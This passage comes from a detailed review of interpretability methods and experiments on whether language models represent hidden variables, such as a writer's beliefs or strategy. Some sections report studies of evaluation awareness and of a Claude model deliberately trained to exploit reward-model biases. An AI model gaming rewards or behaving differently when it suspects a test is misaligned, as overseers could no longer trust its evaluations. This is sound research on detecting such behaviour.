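Real models also never match the distribution of text exactly, and models with very similar predictions can have very different internal representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this by constructing pairs of models whose predictions become arbitrarily close, measured by average KL divergence, while no linear map relates their activations. Both models are nearly certain of the same answer, so the way they divide the remaining probability among wrong answers hardly affects the divergence, even though it depends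 on how the activations are arranged.

Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to sort small photographs into ten classes and found similar mismatches between networks that performed about equally well. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar activations. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between models, based on how log-probability ratios vary, and prove that models close by this measure have similar activations. It's unclear how much the negative result matters for language, because the next word is often far from certain. But it could matter for rare hidden variables, since two models can have nearly equal losses even when only one tracks such a variable.

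### A strategy variable that does nothing

In some texts the writer's procedure is visible, and the difficulty is to get a model to represent it as a separate variable. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, start with a trained model that solves problems in several ways. They try to split it into two parts. A router r(z | x) gives probabilities for a hidden strategy z when shown problem x, and a generator g(y | x, z) writes a solution y using that strategy. Together the parts must reproduce the original model:

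p(y | x) = Σ r(z | x) × g(y | x, z)

In their system z is a list of continuous numbers, so an integral replaces the sum.

The generator can always satisfy this equation by ignoring z and producing p(y | x) for every value of z. The fit is then perfect, but z has no effect on the output.

The standard method for learning hidden variables, variational training, doesn't prevent this. It uses a helper network q(z | x, y), which guesses the strategy from the finished solution. Altabaa and Lafferty show that the quantity it minimizes equals

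−log p(y | x) + KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x, y))

The first term measures how well the two parts together fit the solutions. The second measures how far the helper's guesses are from the correct probabilities for z, given the current router and generator. If the generator ignores z, a solution carries no information about z, so the helper can bring the second term to zero by copying the router. A split that ignores z therefore achieves the best possible score. Training also starts very close to such a split, because the generator begins as a copy of a model that has no z.

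Variational training penalizes the helper for departing from the router, with a weight β. The analysis also shows that the reward for information that z carries about the solution is proportional to 1 − β. The standard method sets β to 1, so it gives no reward for that information.

To test alternatives, Altabaa and Lafferty built a benchmark with six kinds of problem: adding lists of numbers, sorting, finding paths on a grid, solving linear equations, converting between number bases and adding three-digit numbers. Each has three strategies that reach the same answer through different written steps. For 348 + 274, one strategy adds the digits from right to left and carries. Another adds 300 + 200, 40 + 70 and 8 + 4, then combines 500, 110 and 12 to get 622. The researchers used the strategy labels only for evaluation, not to train the split.

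Some tokens in a solution reveal its strategy more than others, and Altabaa and Lafferty's modified objective makes use of this. Once a solution has begun with 300 + 200 = 500, most of what follows is predictable. The original model assigns the lowest probabilities to the few tokens where the solution could have gone another way. The modified objective therefore gives more weight to the loss on tokens with higher surprisal (−log p) under the original model. It also divides the loss by the original model's average loss, so that the reward for using z doesn't become negligible when that model already predicts well.

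The researchers evaluated z by choosing a value for one problem, reusing it on another problem of the same kind and checking whether both solutions used the same strategy. If z had no effect, the strategies would match about one time in three. In experiments with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, both standard variational training and the modified objective preserved valid solutions, but only the modified objective aligned z with the strategies. Alignment weakened when the researchers reversed the weighting so that predictable tokens counted most. Even with the modified objective, the same region of z could represent different strategies in different kinds of problem.

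A different benchmark could have produced a different result. Altabaa and Lafferty's theory implies that if nothing favours simple explanations, z will capture whatever carries the most information about the solution, which might be the solution's length or formatting. Their benchmark is synthetic, and they do not establish whether the method works on open-ended reasoning.

Before training any split, they also found that linear probes could read the strategy from the original model's activations, especially at positions where the steps specific to a strategy appear. So the activations contained this information, although no separate variable held it. But the probes may be detecting what the written solution already makes obvious. The benchmark picks strategies at random, independently of the problem, so a probe can succeed only after part of the solution has been written.

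Ordinary next-token training doesn't require a separate strategy variable either, as the previous section explained, but the probes still found information about strategies in the activations.

### Does form determine meaning?

A more radical objection is that text can't reveal what words mean, let alone what a writer was thinking. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form, such as a string of written words, and what somebody intends to communicate with it. Those intentions are usually about something outside language. Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on form can't learn meaning, because it never observes the intentions.

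In their best-known illustration, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, but has never seen anything they write about. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander is being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

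The argument behind the bear example is about identifiability, and it is more persuasive than the example itself. People have written so much about bears and sticks that an octopus that had read it all could probably send useful advice. A better example is a mirror image of the Earth, whose inhabitants write exactly the same texts as we do but use "left" for the side we call right. No one could tell from any amount of text which of the two worlds it came from.

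This supports Bender and Koller on how words refer to things, but it doesn't refute the claim about writers. A model could represent that someone believes the keys are in the left-hand drawer and will look there first, even if nothing ties "left" to a particular side.

William Merrill and colleagues have tried to treat the dispute mathematically, and their results support both sides. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) considers a learner that sees assertions, such as a line of computer code stating that 2 + 3 equals 5. Assertions show which expressions have the same value, but not what that value is. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can build representations that preserve these equalities. But if values depend on context, as the value of a variable in a program does, the task can become uncomputable, meaning that no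 algorithm could succeed for every language of that type. This result concerns exact recovery in the worst case, so a learner might still do well on most of the language it encounters.

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that a perfect next-token predictor contains enough information to tell which sentences entail which, provided that the text comes from "Gricean" speakers. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "I bought a poodle" entails "I bought a dog". Gricean speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, try to be informative while avoiding unnecessary effort.

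The proof uses the fact that an entailed sentence is redundant. After "I bought a poodle", adding "I bought a dog" tells the listener nothing new, just as saying "I bought a dog" twice would. So for sentences x and y, one can compare how likely y is after x with how likely y is after itself, each relative to the chance that the speaker stops:

score = log [p(y | x) / p(stop | x)] − log [p(y | y) / p(stop | y)]

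If x entails y, y adds no information in either case, so its probability depends only on the effort of saying it, and the score is zero. If x doesn't entail y, a Gricean speaker sometimes has a reason to add y, so the score is higher.

Text alone doesn't settle which sentences entail which here, because the proof also assumes what speakers want. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), a follow-up by Merrill and other colleagues, reports that a test similar to the original one detected entailment in real language models well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. People often repeat themselves, and state a conclusion after giving the evidence for it, so entailed sentences can be more likely where the theory makes them less likely. Anyone who relied on the theory's assumptions about speakers would therefore have misinterpreted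 the models' predictions.

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) gives another negative answer, using a more forgiving standard than exact recovery. It sets limits on how accurately pragmatic meaning, which is what a speaker intends on a particular occasion, can be recovered from any representation of the text alone. The text alone lacks the context outside the language. "It's cold in here" might be a complaint or a request to close the window, and a model can't tell which from a transcript of those four words. If a novelist adds that the host got up and shut the window, the text supplies part of the missing context.

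## How do researchers look for a hidden variable inside a model, and how can they be fooled?

Suppose a model is predicting the answers of a pupil who may forget to carry, as in the earlier example. To find out whether it represents the pupil's procedure, researchers examine its activations. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation vector by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

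p(pupil forgets to carry) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the activation vector, w is the list of coefficients and b is a constant. Researchers fit w and b to transcripts where they know which kind of pupil is answering, and leave the model unchanged. Suppose h has only two entries, w is (2, −1) and b is −0.5. An activation of (1.5, 0.5) gives a total of 2 and a probability of 0.88, while (0.2, 0.9) gives −1 and 0.27.

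Real activation vectors are much longer. A probe with 4,096 coefficients can almost always fit 4,000 training transcripts perfectly, even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore measure its accuracy on transcripts it wasn't trained on.

### What a probe may have learned instead

High accuracy on new text can still come from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also made a control task by randomly assigning each word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, so "cat" might always be labeled a verb. ELMo could not have learned these random labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing each word's label.

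A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real part-of-speech labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The extra layer barely helped with real parts of speech but greatly helped with memorizing random labels. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Barez and colleagues write that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe found the property or exploited something else.

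Another comparison uses a network with the same architecture but random weights. This network has learned nothing about pupils, but its activations still carry information about the words in the transcript, and a probe might learn to infer the rest from them. If the probe does equally well on this network, its success on the trained model is no evidence that the model learned about pupils in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels also dropped substantially with an untrained network. Control-task accuracy therefore depends partly on the model, so selectivity doesn't cleanly isolate what the probe learned.

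A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies the hidden variable. In the pupil transcripts, every wrong answer comes from forgetting to carry, so a probe meant to detect that error might detect only that the pupil has made a mistake. Testing the probe on pupils who make other mistakes would show whether this is happening.

Researchers have used probes as evidence that models can tell a test from ordinary use. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) found that a probe of this kind had learned to recognize the format of the text instead. She trained it on Llama 3.1 8B, using benchmark questions and the opening messages of ordinary chats. The probe classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests. But it also classified 94.5% of ordinary messages as tests once another model had rewritten them in benchmark format, and it missed every item from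 a test made up of casual dialogue.

Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognized all the casual test items. Devbunova concludes that this probe learned the underlying concept, but it may have learned to recognize the datasets, since the items used to evaluate it came from the same datasets as its training items. The probe classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests.

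Researchers can also design a control for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Success rates differed by position, so a probe could have scored well on an activation by detecting only its position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels they had shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls.

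A probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is missing from the model. As *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, it shows only that a linear probe can't read the property at the chosen layer and position.

### Changing the activations

In the flight-recommendation experiment, researchers could use probes to decode the user's preferences from upper layers where overwriting them had no effect. To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers therefore also intervene on activations, mainly by steering, ablation and patching.

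Steering adds a vector v to an activation h, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. To get v, researchers often take the average activation for one set of texts, such as transcripts of pupils who forget to carry, and subtract the average for another set, such as transcripts of pupils who carry. Ablation removes the part of the activation along v. If v has length 1, h becomes h − (v · h)v. For example, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then v · h is 2 and ablation leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v.

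Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. A model that reads "The king from Paris said that" will probably continue with "he". Researchers can record its activation at "king", then run the model on the same sentence with "queen" in place of "king" and insert the recorded activation at "queen". If the model now predicts "he", the activation carried information that affects its choice of pronoun. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) patches each layer in turn to find where in a network such information matters.

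These methods can mislead researchers. A steering vector contains every average difference between the two sets of texts used to make it, so if the pupils who forget to carry are also younger, adding the vector might make the model imitate a younger child. Ablation can appear to have no effect because later layers compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

Interventions can also push a model into states it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this is common across many methods, and notes that some experiments multiply a feature's strength by as much as 15. This is often harmless because later layers ignore the unnatural part. But it can also activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and that pathway may happen to produce the answer the researchers predicted.

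*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this by planting such pathways in four language models. Each pathway consisted of artificial neurons with a threshold just above the highest input they received from any prompt in the study, so it stayed inactive in normal use. The researchers could switch the pathways off to see which interventions had depended on them. One popular method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that swapping activations along it produces the desired answer. On the pronoun task, between 81% and 100% of the method's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range.

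Measuring the distance from the changed activation to the nearest natural one didn't help identify misleading successes, and did worse than chance on the pronoun task. A better check was to hold later neurons within their normal ranges and see whether the effect disappeared. But this was unreliable for pathways that kept each neuron within its normal range and made only the combination of activations unnatural.

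Planted pathways show that the error is possible, and Liu and Chen also looked for it in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one restricted form of the search, on a task that involved choosing singular or plural verbs. The error seems uncommon in GPT-2 and Pythia but not negligible in Qwen2.5-7B, and the check could have missed cases.

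### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Probes can find only what researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of features, each with a direction d, and approximates any activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each f is the strength of a feature and is never negative. In the simplest version, training minimizes the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, so most strengths are zero for any one activation. An activation from the middle of an angry letter about football might be approximated as 3.1 times one direction plus 2.4 times another. Researchers or another language model then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

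The names can be wrong. A feature labeled "anger" might respond only to exclamation marks. The sum of features also leaves out part of the activation, and an autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature for something rare in its training text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Claude that Anthropic researchers trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's outputs during training. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for some of the resulting habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting the biases.

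An attribution graph uses such features to trace how a model arrived at one output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the output. Researchers calculate the link between two features by multiplying the first feature's strength by a gradient, which measures how much a small change in the first would change the second. If the first feature has strength 3, and each extra unit of it would raise the second by 0.4, the link has strength 1.2. The links with large values form a diagram of the computation.

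Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to investigate why Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 491 to a sum after a rigged calculator returned 492. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" from before the calculator's reply outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the reply.

Attribution graphs are built from features, so they miss whatever the features miss and use feature labels that may be wrong. Their links are calculated from gradients, which are exact only for tiny changes, so the links are estimates that researchers need to test with interventions. To keep the calculation linear, researchers often hold the model's attention fixed. The graph then shows what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions. Each graph also describes only one output, and the model may compute the next one differently.

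### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens is a simple way to read an earlier layer. It converts that layer's activations into next-token probabilities the same way the model normally converts its final activations. It works fairly well near the end of the network but often produces gibberish for earlier layers, because they represent information differently.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for this. It works in four steps:

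1. Choose a layer and a position in a text, and calculate how a tiny change in each entry of the activation there would change each entry of the final activations, at that position and every later one. The resulting table of derivatives is a Jacobian matrix.
2. Average these matrices over positions and over many unrelated texts. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The result is one matrix J for each layer.
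3. To read an activation h from that layer, multiply it by J and apply the model's usual final conversion.
4. Rank all the tokens in the vocabulary by their scores.

In symbols, with W as the matrix that turns final activations into token scores and "norm" as the model's usual rescaling:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

The top tokens are words that this activation would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across contexts. The effect is averaged because an activation may act unusually in one particular sentence. In a demonstration, *J-Space* (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26 of 34, but with the Jacobian lens, "spiders" was the top word from layer 22.

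An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each earlier layer. It tends to show the answer too early, because a good predictor can guess the conclusion before the model has computed it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* explains that a learned predictor picks up whatever usually follows from a concept, whereas a derivative measures the effect of slightly increasing that concept, which leaves little room for further associations.

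Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets, although it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The review's author replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. But *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on that much older and smaller model. A shortage of texts probably doesn't explain the failure, since that attempt used 30 and then 150, and Gurnee and colleagues needed only 10 to beat the other lenses. The method may work less well on small models.

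The lens can show only concepts that are single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". It also gives an unordered list of words, so "angry", "Anna" and "Tom" could mean that Anna is angry with Tom or that Tom is angry with Anna. This seriously limits its use for studying what a model represents about people. In roughly the first third of a network, the results are mostly noise.

The lens can also miss information that the model is using, including facts about the writer. When Gurnee and colleagues had Claude continue a passage in the past tense, its predictions fit the tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when they asked Claude when the events took place. The same happened with the author's dialect.

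*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested the lens on a model set up to produce a marker in some of its responses. Gurnee and colleagues' way of reading the lens predicted the marker with a median score of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using a longer list of relevant words raised the score to 0.72, so results depend on which words researchers count.

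### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in whole sentences. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor estimates the activation from that description alone.

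Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and list what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to reconstruct the activations from the lists. The two models then trained together without example descriptions. The verbalizer wrote several descriptions of each activation and received a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor reproduce the activation more accurately.

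The researchers measured success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

The score rose from 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage to 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. The two models might have used a private code to achieve this, but paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

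In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) independently tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They gave the autoencoders' descriptions to another language model that couldn't see the original text. It correctly answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about features of the text such as topic, sentiment and grammar, and picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

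Yet the original text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but two sound like Grizzell, which may have helped the reconstructor. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that a description can identify an activation while being wrong about what it does.

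Lek and colleagues' figures do not mean that most claims are wrong about the activation, because a correct description of what the model expects next would also count as unsupported if the text hadn't yet said it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. In their runs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models, unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved.

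Another problem, particularly for hidden variables, is that the verbalizer is a capable language model and may make its own inferences. If an activation contained only "letter to a landlord about a broken boiler", the verbalizer might add that the writer is angry, even if the model under study had not inferred that.

Nobody can directly check what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should affect its beliefs. They counted how often descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mentioned that the model might be taking a test. This happened in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. It also happened in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. When they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same. But the rewritten questions were also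 formatted less like a benchmark, and format is the cue that made the results of Devbunova's first probe misleading.

They obtained stronger evidence by editing a description. The user had asked for an odd number, but the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Claude usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of one activation, rebuilt the activation from both versions of the description, and added the difference between the two results to the original activation. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. Because the edit reversed which numbers earned a reward, Claude wasn't simply repeating an inserted word. However, Claude's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, and the experiment didn't appear to replicate on the public version.

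### A ladder of evidence

The evidence that a model represents a hidden variable can reach three levels, which the pupil who may forget to carry illustrates:

1. **The variable is decodable.** A method such as a probe can tell from the activations whether the pupil tends to forget, and it does better than suitable controls.
2. **The model uses it.** Changing that part of the activations changes the answers the model predicts.
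3. **The model uses it in the way the hypothesis says.** Suppose researchers lower the model's estimate that the pupil forgets from 82% to 20%. The probability of the no-carry answer to 38 + 14 should fall from about 0.75 to 0.22, while the prediction for 31 + 25, which needs no carrying, should stay the same.

A model could pass the first two tests if it had learned only that one wrong answer makes another more likely. It would fail the third, because the intervention would also affect its prediction for 31 + 25.

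Words from the Jacobian lens belong on the first level because, although the lens is built from causal effects, those effects are averaged over other texts. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats them as descriptive, not as evidence that the model uses the information. To test for use, Gurnee and colleagues swap the strengths of two words' directions and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. *J-Space* reports that swapping one country for another produced the matching capital, language or continent in 76 of 192 trials. This is evidence of use, but a complete account of how the model answers would also have to explain the 116 trials in which the swap did not produce the matching answer.

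At the third level, researchers must also state in advance where the variable is and how it should affect the output. Liu and Chen cite earlier work showing that a flexible enough mapping can make any network appear to follow any algorithm. Copying activations from real transcripts of pupils who carry is therefore a safer test than searching for any change that produces the predicted answer.

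## Do models learn hidden variables when the right answer is known?

Researchers can't look up what a real writer was thinking, so they can't check whether a model has inferred it correctly. Some instead generate text from a hidden variable that they choose. They then know its value at every token, and can often calculate the best possible estimate of it from the text so far. They train a network on the text alone and check whether its activations contain that estimate.

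### Beliefs about a hidden Markov model

Most of these experiments use a hidden Markov model, the kind of process in Xie and colleagues' theorem. This process emits tokens as it moves at random between hidden states, and each move depends only on the current state.

A process called Mess3 has three hidden states and three letters, A, B and C, one for each state. At each step it stays where it is 90% of the time and moves to each of the other states 5% of the time. It then emits the letter that matches its state 85% of the time, and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time. An observer who sees only the letters can update a belief state with the rule

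new(j) ∝ Σ old(i) × p(j | i) × p(letter | j)

where the sum runs over all the states i that the process might have been in. The observer then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the observer starts with no idea of the state and sees the letter A. The probability of state A rises from 33% to 85%. The state may change before the next letter, so the probability of state A then drops to 77%, with 11% for each of the others. If the next letter is B, the probabilities become 36% for state A, 59% for state B and 5% for state C. If the letters came in the order B, A, the figures for states A and B would be swapped, so the observer can't work out the probabilities just by counting letters.

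Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Each letter moves all the points by a fixed rule, so the full set of possible beliefs is a fractal made of three smaller, distorted copies of itself, one for each letter the observer might have seen last.

### A fractal in the activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) wanted to make ideas like Sutskever's precise enough to test. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, they trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences, then fitted a linear regression from its 64-number activations to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared in the regression's output.

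The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the network's architecture alone didn't produce it. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the correct beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so it can't produce a fractal from just any set of activations.

In Mess3, however, a belief is almost the same as a prediction. With the probabilities above, the chance that the next letter is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × (the belief in state A). A network that predicts letters accurately will therefore contain the beliefs in some form, even if it has no separate estimate of the state.

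Shai and colleagues' other process avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. In a network trained on this process, distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-bit predictions explained only 31%. The representations therefore contained information that would affect only predictions after the next one.

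The regression recovered these beliefs only from the activations of all the layers together, which gave it several times as many inputs. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so training produced a linear format that the task doesn't require.

### Does the network use the beliefs?

A probe's accuracy on a small network can overstate what the network has learned. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states until their loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible. Probes recovered the correct beliefs with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93. But they did about as well on a network with random weights, and a probe that saw only the last four tokens did at least as well. Recent tokens largely determine the belief in these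 processes, so the probes' success may not be a result of training. Shai and colleagues' result is less vulnerable to this objection, because their regression's error fell as the network trained.

X got better evidence from interventions that replaced an activation with the average activation for a chosen state. When tokens usually revealed the state, this reduced the divergence between the network's predictions and the correct ones for that state from 0.79 to 0.32. Inserting the average for a wrong state raised the divergence to 0.94. When tokens revealed little about the state, the choice of state no longer made this difference.

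In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) intervened on the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained. An ordinary regression recovered the beliefs from the activations almost perfectly, but changing the activations along the directions it found barely affected the network's predictions. More than 90% of the regression's weight was on a single direction in which the activations hardly varied. They also tried ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, and chose the penalty size that made interventions work best. Its squared error in recovering the beliefs was about 40 times larger, but interventions along its directions mostly changed the predictions as they should have.

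So the network uses something close to the correct beliefs, but the directions it uses give a visibly distorted fractal. Some of the near-perfect version's precision comes from differences in the activations that don't affect the output. Emneby and colleagues also intervened just before the output, where it is hard to tell a changed belief from a changed prediction in Mess3.

### How attention builds the pattern

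Bayes' rule takes the letters one at a time, whereas attention draws on all the earlier letters at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers get round this. They found that attention treats each letter as a separate piece of evidence and adds the pieces up:

estimate = 1/3 + Σ (1 − 3x)ⁿ × [p(state | the letter n places back) − 1/3]

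Here x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, and n is 0 for the latest letter. If x is 0.15, a letter's influence shrinks to 55% of its previous size with each new letter. Piotrowski and colleagues used this to derive how much attention the network should give each earlier position, and the trained network's attention closely matched their prediction.

Adding up the evidence gives only an approximation. Suppose x is 0.15 and each state emits its own letter 60% of the time. After A, A, A, the sum gives state A a probability of 83% instead of the correct 79%. The activations just after attention formed a different fractal from the one Bayes' rule predicts, and the feed-forward part of the network then changed it into the correct shape.

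The theory also predicted that networks with one attention head would fail in some cases. If x is 0.4, the process leaves its state 80% of the time, so seeing an A makes state A less likely at the next step and more likely at the one after. Each letter's influence keeps changing sign, but attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely in such cases, but two heads solved the problem by acting in opposite directions.

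This is some of the most detailed evidence that a network computes beliefs about a hidden variable, because the researchers predicted the parts of the computation from theory and then found them in the network. It also shows that a network can reach the same beliefs as a step-by-step reasoner without taking the same steps.

### Several hidden variables at once

A writer has a mood, a purpose and a level of knowledge at the same time. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single token with 432 possible values. Nothing in the text indicated that a token had five parts.

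Each process had a three-dimensional hidden state. A single belief covering every combination of their states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would need 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations, and the five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Networks with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

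The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. Since an observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, beliefs about the five processes become linked, and keeping them separate loses information. The networks still came to use about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, they later used more.

Separate beliefs would ease the capacity problem in Liu and colleagues' theorem, so a model could keep track of many facts about a writer, but it would miss the links between them. For example, someone who writes "Great, another meeting" is probably either sincere and pleased or sarcastic and annoyed. A model with separate beliefs about sarcasm and mood couldn't represent that sarcasm and annoyance go together here.

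### A hidden variable planted in natural-looking text

The experiments so far used artificial languages in which the hidden variables explain everything there is to learn. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a hidden variable to text much closer to English.

Jerpelea generated text with Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, steering it by adding one of eight directions from a sparse autoencoder to its activations. The eight directions were nearly perpendicular and didn't tend to be active together in ordinary text. Jerpelea arranged them in a ring in an arbitrary order. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 95% and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours, so each one lasted about 20 tokens on average. This produced 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, which read like ordinary web text. A student model with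 110 million parameters trained from scratch on these documents, without any information about the steering.

Jerpelea could calculate the ideal beliefs because the steering never altered Gemma's record of the earlier text, so past steering could affect the next token only through the text itself. An ideal observer with access to Gemma can calculate how likely each token was under each of the eight directions, then update its beliefs with the same rule as for Mess3. Each token provides only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence, or 1 to 2 nats over an average stay, while identifying one of eight equally likely directions takes about 2.1 nats. Even the ideal observer's best guess was right only 76.2% of the time.

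A ridge probe on the student's best layer predicted the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The probe's best guess of the active direction was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among the eight directions. This is about three-quarters of the ideal observer's accuracy, even though the student is a much smaller model and never had access to Gemma.

Jerpelea trained two other students as controls, one of them on text that Gemma wrote without steering. Probes on this student matched the beliefs poorly but still predicted the direction better than chance, because the eight directions correspond to features that ordinary text also has.

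The other control learned from text with the same eight directions and the same 95% chance of staying, but its jumps could go to any of the other seven directions. On the ring documents, a probe of this control matched the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of about 52%. Most of the main student's success therefore came from recognizing how each direction affects the text, which doesn't require learning the ring.

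Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to knowing which directions can follow which. To check this, Jerpelea compared the two students on only the part of each document before the first switch, where that knowledge helps little or not at all. They did equally well there, as this explanation predicts.

### Did the student learn the ring?

A model could track the eight states without representing them as neighbours on a ring. To see how the student arranged them, Jerpelea averaged its activations over all the tokens in each state and plotted the eight averages in the two dimensions where they varied most. They formed a ring in the right order.

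Jerpelea realized that this result was misleading. Just after a switch from state 2 to state 3, the activations may still contain traces of state 2. The average for state 3 would then include some of states 2 and 4, and the same applies to every other state and its neighbours. This mixing alone would pull neighbouring points together into a ring, even if the student had learned nothing about the order.

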